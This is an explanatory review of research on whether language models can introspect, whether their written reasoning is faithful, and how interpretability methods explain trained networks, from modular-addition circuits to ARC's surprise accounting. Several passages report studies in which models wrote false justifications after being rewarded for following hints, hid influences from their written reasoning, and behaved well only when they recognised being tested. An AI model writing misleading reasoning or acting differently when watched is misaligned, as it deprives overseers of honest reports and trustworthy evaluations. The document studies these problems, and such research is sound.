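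At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it appeared to notice the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

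Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent the state *as* a state of its own, so a tendency to produce the word "bread", for example, is not enough. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last criterion.

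Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) examined the smaller Gemma 3. The table gives the results. For Lederman and Mahowald's models, each rate comes from the best layer for that measure. The studies graded answers differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

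| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

There were no false alarms in 30 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Even so, the gap between trials with and without an injection is too large to be chance.

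Noticing an injected concept and naming it seem to be separate abilities. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but often have to guess what it is.

Macar and colleagues found a mechanism that fits this. Some features make the model answer "no" by default, and other features, which respond to many kinds of disturbance, can switch them off. Naming the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. Before its final stages of training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Those stages trained it to distinguish the two cases, but also made it tend not to report injections it could detect, which is why suppressing refusals helped so much.

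### What did the models notice?

The first doubt is whether some injections simply make a model agree with strange suggestions. In 29 per cent of trials with one injection setting, Qwen reported that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it also reported injections into *another* model as often as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore relied on settings where Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these other suggestions.

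In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept, but injected nothing into its activations. Llama 70B and a smaller Qwen model often reported this as an injected thought. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell the first two apart.

The models may therefore be detecting something unusual without representing it as a change in their own activations. Similarly, a car's oil light comes on when the pressure drops, but we would not call that introspection. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude this way because Anthropic does not release its weights. They do not claim that models are incapable of introspection, only that success in the original experiment does not establish it.

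A simpler task shows that a correct report may need little self-inspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to answer the same question. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of its first long stages of training, the model reached 89.6 per cent.

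Even in a network with random weights, the probe found the right sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. The alteration leaves a trace that the network passes along even before training, and the model later learns to report the alteration. Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. But if such an obvious trace is available, success at this task is weak evidence that a model could report something less obvious, such as how it adds.

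A state can also affect what a model does without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a pattern that represents pain in language models. The pattern changed the models' behaviour and was still detectable where they formed their answers, and they could learn to name it without error. Without that training, however, they reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than they did with control patterns.

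### When written reasoning does the work

Models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these steps can help to produce the answer. If Claude had first written that 6 and 9 make 15, carried the 1, and used those lines to work out the tens, the same words that misdescribed its method would have been a true account of it. (How it knew that 6 and 9 make 15 would still be unwritten.)

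A model may reach its answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning. Researchers can test for it by changing one of the written steps. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, which gives 4,042. If researchers change the 282 to 292 and the model answers 4,052, it was using the written steps. If it still answers 4,042, either it got the answer some other way or it corrected the mistake.

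*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this kind of test and finds that how much the written steps matter depends on the difficulty of the task. This makes sense, because a model may not need written steps to solve an easy problem. Similarly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it matches the process behind the answer, when the model needs it to do well. In other cases, models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

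A model's written reasoning can also contribute to its answer and still leave out an important influence. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answers, and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

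These rates may understate how faithful the reasoning is. Exame also reports an objection from Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Results also vary widely between models, so no single percentage can describe written reasoning in general. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which 12 openly available models scored between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent for faithfulness. The scores depended more on how developers had trained the models than on the models' size. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions earlier evidence, from a study that used only one kind of hint, that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others.

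### Do models confabulate as people do?

Lederman and Mahowald compare the models that guessed "apple" with the people Nisbett and Wilson described, who gave plausible reasons for their choices without knowing the real causes. Another of Lindsey's experiments seems even closer to what Nisbett and Wilson described. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant it. The model called it an accident. But when they had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it said it had meant the word.

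People sometimes do well at such reports. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation researchers have found between people's reported preferences and those revealed by their choices is about 0.80, close to the trained models' 0.75. The tasks were not identical, but both results suggest that people and models can report some things about their decisions well and others badly.

The comparison with the ball catchers is weaker for addition. Their theories were not true of anyone, but Claude could accurately describe how people add while adding in another way, because it learned the description and the skill separately. A child who says they carried the 1, however, is often right, because they learned to add by following a method a teacher described.

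A model's denial is also harder to interpret than a shopper's. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice probably believed what they said. When Gemma denies detecting an injection, it may have failed to detect one, or its training may have discouraged it from reporting one. The experiments do not show whether it has any belief about the injection.

However, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is much easier to check than a person's, because researchers can rerun a conversation with one feature changed. Nisbett and Wilson could not rerun a shopper's choice with only the order of the stockings changed.

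## What would an observer have to grasp in order to understand a trained network?

Researchers can rerun a network with one feature changed because they have every number in it, but they may still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. That physicist might still have no idea why it rained. (Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal causes.)

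Size is only part of the problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 70 + 60 the answer is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, except that the clock has 113 hours. The network has only about 227,000 weights, few enough to read in less than three days, but reading them would not show how it adds.

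### What is missing when every weight is known

In 2009 the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity, which Beisbart (2021) quotes and criticises in *Opacity thought through*. On this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of them. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anybody could examine.

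By this definition, the addition network may not be essentially opaque, because someone with a pocket calculator could check every multiplication behind one sum in a few months. Checking them would not show how the network adds, so either the multiplications are the wrong elements or knowing the elements is not enough. Beisbart raises a similar problem for simulations. If the elements are whole stages of a calculation, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

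Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to clarify the definition in 2018 by asking whether people can check the steps by hand. (The idea comes from a dispute about the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 cases.) But the person with the calculator has checked the steps and confirmed that 17 follows from the weights. Beisbart's own proposal fits this case better. He calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise.

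In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency that help to describe what the person with the calculator lacks: knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened when it ran on a particular occasion. The second kind is hard to apply to a trained network because the code is short and readable, but what it does depends on the weights. An observer would need to know which weights perform which part of the computation.

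In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to understand any machine that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A network that had memorised all 12,769 possible sums and one that worked them out would match at the computational level, and both could use the same kinds of multiplication on the same chip, but they would differ at the algorithmic level.

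| What an observer might know | In the addition network | Known when training ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Creel: the algorithm | Whether it looks up sums or works them out, and how | No |
| Creel: how the parts carry it out | Which units do which part of the work | No |
| Creel: one particular run | Every activation for 70 + 60 | Yes |
| Marr: computational level | The remainder of a + b after dividing by 113 | Yes |
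| Marr: algorithmic level | How it represents 70 and combines it with 60 | No |
| Marr: implementation level | The multiplications, and the chip that does them | Yes |

### Understanding the recipe, or the world

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest looking for understanding in the code that defines a network and how it learns. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They specify its architecture (how the layers connect), the goal of its training and the rule for adjusting its weights. People understand those lines well enough to teach them and adapt them to new tasks.

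The trained weights are harder to understand because they hold what the network learned from the world, and much of the world has no short summary. In Lillicrap and Kording's example, adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song, but no principle connects these facts. Three rules are enough never to lose at noughts and crosses, even though it has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Engineers have compressed networks that recognise everyday images, but not readily to fewer than about 100,000 numbers, and people can't understand those either.

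Lillicrap and Kording accept that knowing the recipe does not tell anyone how a trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog. It may not even tell them whether the network can do its task. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through them but still did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the new sums right only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

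The architecture, goal and learning rule stayed the same throughout training, so someone who knew only those could not have said whether the network, at a given moment, had learned to add or had only memorised its examples. The learning rule does help to explain why the network eventually learned. Part of it, *weight decay*, keeps shrinking the weights, and without this or a similar pressure the networks did not grok. But to trace the stages of learning, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network added, then measured how far earlier versions relied on the same method.

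The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that an opaque model can help people understand the world, rather than the model itself, if there is good evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Doctors already have a lot of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding of the disease even if they cannot read its weights. She contrasted this with a network that researchers said could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, for which there was no comparable evidence.

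That seems right about diseases, but it leaves open what a particular network will do. Everybody knows that horses look different from other animals, but the horse classifier still based some of its answers on a watermark. To predict how a network will treat the next photograph, an observer needs to know what it responds to, as well as what it should respond to.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that their network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. The method they described has four steps:

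1. Place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. The network uses five circles, and on circle k the angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113.
2. Combine the angles for a and b to get the angle for a + b.
3. Give each possible answer c a score that is highest when its angle matches that of a + b.
4. Add up the scores from all the circles and choose the answer with the highest total.

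The position of a number on a circle is given by the cosine and sine of its angle. The second step uses an identity from school trigonometry, with a similar one for the sine:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The total score for an answer c is then, roughly, the sum over the five circles of

cos(w(a + b − c))

The five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When k is 14, each increase of 1 turns the angle by about 44.6 degrees, so 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns and return to the start. The number 70 is at 242.1 degrees and 60 is at 156.1. These add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, the position of 17. No separate step is needed to subtract 113, because 14 full turns leave the direction unchanged.

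The table compares the scores for the right answer, 17, with those for two wrong ones. It counts the circles equally, although the network gives some of them more weight.

| Circle (k) | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

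On the first circle alone, 25 scores almost as high as 17, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees nearly make a full turn. The other circles have steps of different sizes, so their scores distinguish 17 from 25.

The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, but a formula can fit the scores without describing how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested how removing frequencies from the scores changed the network's error. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the network's main layer with values from simple formulas, each based on one circle. The error rose by only 3 per cent, and the network was just as accurate.

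In another test they removed from that layer's output the ten patterns that carry the sines and cosines for the five circles. The network then did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Together with the finding that the network adds better without the rest of its machinery, this makes a second, hidden method unlikely.

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that a good description of trained networks would let people build one without training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) does this for a simpler network, using mathematics alone to derive weights that solve the same kind of problem.

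### The step in the middle

Nanda's tests are better evidence for the circles and the final scores than for the step that combines two angles into one. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2023 that some networks combine the angles differently. They named this alternative the "Pizza" and the method from Nanda's team the "Clock".

A Pizza network takes the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. For 70 and 60 on the first circle, this point lies at 199.1 degrees, half the sum of their angles (398.2), so later parts of the network can recover the sum by doubling the angle. The method works poorly if the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then near the centre and its direction is hard to read. Other circles can help, because the same two numbers are at different angles there.

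In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks of both designs, including two that Zhong's team had trained. The supposed Clock network had the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Many of the same researchers had already offered a more general description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what these networks do to an old result in arithmetic, the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because several numbers fit each clue but only 10 fits both. The circles provide less exact clues. Each favours a group of similar answers, and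 only the right answer does well on every circle. This description predicts that much larger clocks need only a few more circles, and the paper's experiments confirmed this.

Even for one of the most closely studied tasks in the field, researchers were still revising a central step of the explanation almost three years later. Removing a circle still has the effect that Nanda and colleagues reported, so the revision did not invalidate the earlier tests. An explanation can be correct about which parts of a network matter but wrong about how they work together.

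### Numbers in language models

The addition network had only one task, so its method might be unusually tidy. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. These models also place numbers on circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and on a line, where larger numbers lie further along. Combining a circle with the line gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

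*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, uses the number 17 as an example. It is at position 1 on the circle of 2, position 2 on the circle of 5, 7 on the circle of 10 and 17 on the circle of 100. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the line and the largest circle give the approximate size. This resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

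To test whether GPT-J, one of the three models, uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's activations for that number with values calculated from the helix for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21. Restoring the model's own activations for the original number raised it by 8.34, while using a formula with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well for multiplication and division, so it is probably only part of how these models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not find exactly how the model turns two helices into one.

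One of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, also places the months on a circle of twelve. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to get the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. An observer might instead expect it to go halfway round the circle.

They showed this by copying parts of the model's activations from one question into another. When they put the pattern for the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they put the pattern from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The same 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, help to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. In Martin Davies's terms, they look like a causal common factor for all four tasks. Llama does represent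 the months in a circle, and stepping around it would fit Llama's correct answers, but Llama does not add that way.

Llama often gives the wrong month for questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues moved the patterns from wrongly answered questions into ordinary sums, 63 per cent of the results were the correct total, which is 30 for the October question. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month, which nobody could have told from its answers.

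Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The model gave the expected total in only a little over 60 per cent of all transfers from months to sums. To change its answers by altering the circles directly, the researchers had to make them ten times their normal size. However, the circles do not seem to be a passing stage of training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026) reports that further training sharpened Llama's existing circles for base-10 numbers.

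### Does every network contain something people can understand?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways for an explanation to match a network. A *behaviourally* faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An *explanatorily* faithful one also predicts intermediate results at each layer that are close to the network's activations there. A printed table of all 12,769 sums would be behaviourally faithful to the addition network but not explanatorily faithful. The Clock is more explanatorily faithful than the table, but if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, it is wrong about the step where the angles combine.

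This makes faithfulness a matter of degree that researchers can measure. A faithful explanation may still mean nothing to a person, since a complete list of the network's activations would be perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

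They argue that a network can handle examples it wasn't trained on only if it has picked up regularities in its training examples, and that a regularity allows a shorter description. They think people understand something by grasping a short description from which they can recover or predict the details. A network that generalises should therefore contain something to understand, unlike one that has memorised random labels.

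The weak point is the step from a shorter description to one that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a compressed computer file isn't easier to understand than the original. An image-recognition network compressed to 100,000 numbers also exploits regularities, but nobody can read it. The addition network was a favourable case because mathematicians had worked out the trigonometry centuries earlier, so the researchers only had to recognise it. There may be no such theory to recognise in how a network tells a worried face from a tired one.

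Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the optimism is misplaced. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people can hold only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the dangers often lie in those exceptions.

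The point about size counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but not against short explanations of its parts, such as Llama's 28 units. The point about exceptions is harder to answer, because an explanation that covers most questions about months may be good science but would not reassure anyone who had to rely on the model's answers to the rest.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. *Saliency maps*, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's decision, but in a 2020 test they barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the units behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across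 many units, which researchers can use to change a model's behaviour without tracing each step. The work on addition partly answers their criticism, since its explanations passed causal tests that saliency maps would fail, but it took years, and people already knew how to describe addition.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Many researchers in the field share some of these doubts. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges its methods by whether they help with specific problems in AI safety. The team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features people can recognise. It found them useful for discovering unexpected things in a model but disappointing on many practical tasks.

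Its main example is a problem Anthropic had when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour (conduct its developers did not want) in the usual tests, but it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations related to this recognition, then subtracted the pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The researchers understood only roughly what was happening inside the model, but that was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

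*An ambitious vision for interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. It compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by changing settings until the fault goes away, without knowing why the fix worked or when it will stop working. It argues that complete understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems that differ from today's.

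The same post argues that explanations are getting simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a language model performed one simple task, and their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words, each with 64 channels. The newer method explains behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But it works on models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so it does not yet explain models that people already use. The post also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of.

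A commenter on the post suggests that although no one could hold all the details of a large model in mind, someone with enough time could perhaps answer any particular question about it. That person would still need to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could change the answer. Nanda and colleagues came close to showing this for the addition network by removing everything except the five circles. Nobody has done this for a whole language model, where other parts sometimes take over when researchers disable one.

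The two camps disagree less about what counts as evidence than their names suggest. Google DeepMind accepts predicting an intervention's effect as a suitable test, and Feucht's experiments with months would qualify. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers will still favour methods that improve a score over methods that explain the model. The risk is real, since the pattern that helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the test without explaining how the model recognises a test.

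Neither side has shown whether explanatory optimism is true of the skills that are hardest to describe. If it is false, the reason may be a limit on what people can understand rather than a property of the networks. Lillicrap and Kording allowed for this in 2019, writing that humans might never understand a network trained on a complex task, but that a future AI might.

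## Can a network be explained in a form that no human can read?

A network too complicated for any person to understand might still have an explanation that a computer could use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, hopes to find such explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation as a text in a formal language, meant to let an algorithm calculate how the network will behave. The text may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as meaningless to people.

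If nobody has to read the explanation, it no longer matters whether it seems clear, and researchers need another way to tell a good explanation from a collection of facts. One possible test comes from mathematical proof.

### Short proofs

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest of several numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they proved in several ways that the network gives the right answer at least a certain percentage of the time. ARC supported the work and discusses it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

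A proof that checks every possible input gives the tightest possible result, but it is very long and offers no insight, like the table of all 12,769 sums for the addition network. The shortest proof establishes only that the network is right at least 0 per cent of the time. The proofs in between use facts about how the network works, and the more of its structure they use, the closer they get to its true accuracy for their length. Length and closeness together therefore measure understanding without relying on anyone's feeling of having understood. This measure agrees with a common view among mathematicians that shorter proofs offer more insight.

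ARC nevertheless thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Suppose that one unit in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to another. To prove that the second unit responds to curves, we would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal. A proof has to allow for the worst effect each such interaction could have, even if the interaction doesn't contribute to the network's success. These allowances add up, and in the work by Gross and colleagues the guaranteed accuracy fell as the proofs got shorter.

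It is also hard to prove that something has *no* pattern. Mathematicians have long expected a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because they know of nothing that would favour one digit over another, but no one has proved it.

ARC wants to allow *heuristic explanations*, which treat the parts of a network as unrelated unless given a reason to think otherwise, and which produce a best guess instead of a guarantee. ARC's heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. But unlike a proven bound, such an estimate changes if someone later discovers another connection between the parts.

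### Counting surprises

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by *surprise accounting*. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left over once you have it

The explanation adds one bit each time it relies on something that could just as easily have been otherwise, so it can't account for everything by listing coincidences.

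ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs feed into two halves, each a branching arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs "true" whatever the inputs are.

1. With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have given "true" or "false". That makes 256 bits of surprise.
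2. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time if its inputs are random. Noticing this adds one bit, because it could have been an AND gate, but the surprise for each of the 256 cases falls from 1 bit to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern, which makes the halves tend to disagree. An OR gate is "true" if either half is, so this raises the chance of "true" from 75 to about 78 per cent. The pattern involves 15 matching pairs of places, and so adds 15 bits.
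4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. These seven pairs add seven bits. Together with the NOT gates, they make one half the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always true.

| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
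| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT gates hardly seem worth including in the explanation at first, because they add almost as much surprise as they remove. They become useful only once the explanation also includes the AND and OR gates.

Nobody could do much better than 23 bits here, because whoever built the circuit chose one half at random and derived the other from it. For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that went into finding its weights, also measured in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, the best explanation might be a table of those facts.

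People can follow the explanation of the circuit, but the accounting doesn't require that they can. ARC therefore doesn't need the conjecture that people can understand whatever a network has learned.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC published a collection of trained networks that are hard to explain even though they have only between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of them, which read a series of numbers one at a time and are trained to find the position of the second largest.

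The smallest of the three has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. It gives each position a score, and its answer depends on which score is higher. The possible inputs fall into six regions, and within each region the difference between the scores has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with positive multipliers a₀ and a₁. Near the line where the two numbers are equal, a small imbalance between the multipliers would give wrong answers. In the two regions where this matters, they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. In the other four regions it is enough that the correct multiplier is the larger. From these facts ARC calculated an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 13,000, very close to what testing shows.

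ARC counts about 40 bits in this explanation: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which multiplier is larger in each of the four easy regions, and 22 for the two close matches. ARC is fairly confident that this is a full understanding, because training probably had to select for those close matches.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers had to use approximate symmetries between its parts, because checking every region would have added too much surprise. They think they more or less understand the network.

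The researchers do not understand the network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but they worked out what five of its 16 units do. One unit roughly keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others leave out a different number. This is useful because when a unit leaves out the largest number, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. The researchers used this idea to design a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, though it needs 22 units.

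A reader learns something from that explanation, but it is incomplete by ARC's standard, because most of the other 11 units are densely connected and the researchers could not calculate the network's accuracy from what they knew. This difficulty is sobering, since a large language model has billions of weights and can easily do the same task.

ARC still had not explained the network when Paul Christiano returned to lead the organisation later in 2026. In the comments on his post *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied that private software had already calculated the accuracy of the largest of the three networks from its weights, and that the result, 0.953019, matched the sampled accuracy in every digit. The match is a reason to doubt the claim, because an accuracy figure based on a million random inputs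 would typically be off by about 0.0002. Unless the sample was enormous, a calculation that did not use the same inputs should have differed from the sampled figure by the fourth decimal place.

### Three events in a million

In practice, ARC mostly compares its estimates with those from random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often an event occurs. Sampling can be used on any network, but it doesn't work for very rare events.

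*Competing with sampling* imagines a program that checks an AI system's outputs for catastrophes. Suppose that it raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold, that each holds once in a million outputs, and that the three are independent. The chance of an alarm is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Waiting for alarms would take about 10¹⁸ outputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate how often each one occurs, using about three million outputs in total, and multiply the results.

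ARC wants to get such predictions from a network's structure, even when that structure is far more complicated. It calls them *mechanistic estimates*, because an algorithm deduces them from how the network works instead of inferring them from sample runs. For a network with an unknown structure, ARC's basic conjecture is the more modest *matching sampling principle*, which holds that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling.

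Stating the principle takes several symbols:

- M is the network's design, such as its number of layers, and θ is its list of weights.
- c and x are two parts of the network's input. A question about the network fixes c and asks for the average output, A(c), over all values of x. V(c) is the variance of those outputs, a measure of how much they differ.
- π is the explanation. It can be no longer than some fixed multiple of the length of θ.
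- G is the estimator, the algorithm that uses θ and π to estimate A(c).
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε requires a better estimate but allows more time.

The principle claims that for every design M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, that meet three conditions for every ε:

1. *Time*: G takes at most a fixed multiple of T/ε², where T is the time needed to run the network once.
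2. *Error*: averaged over random choices of c, (G's estimate − A(c))² is no more than ε² × V(c).
3. *Method*: G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error must be no more than a ten-thousandth of the variance, which is the error expected from averaging 10,000 random runs. For a network that answers "yes" half the time, both methods would typically be off by about half a percentage point.

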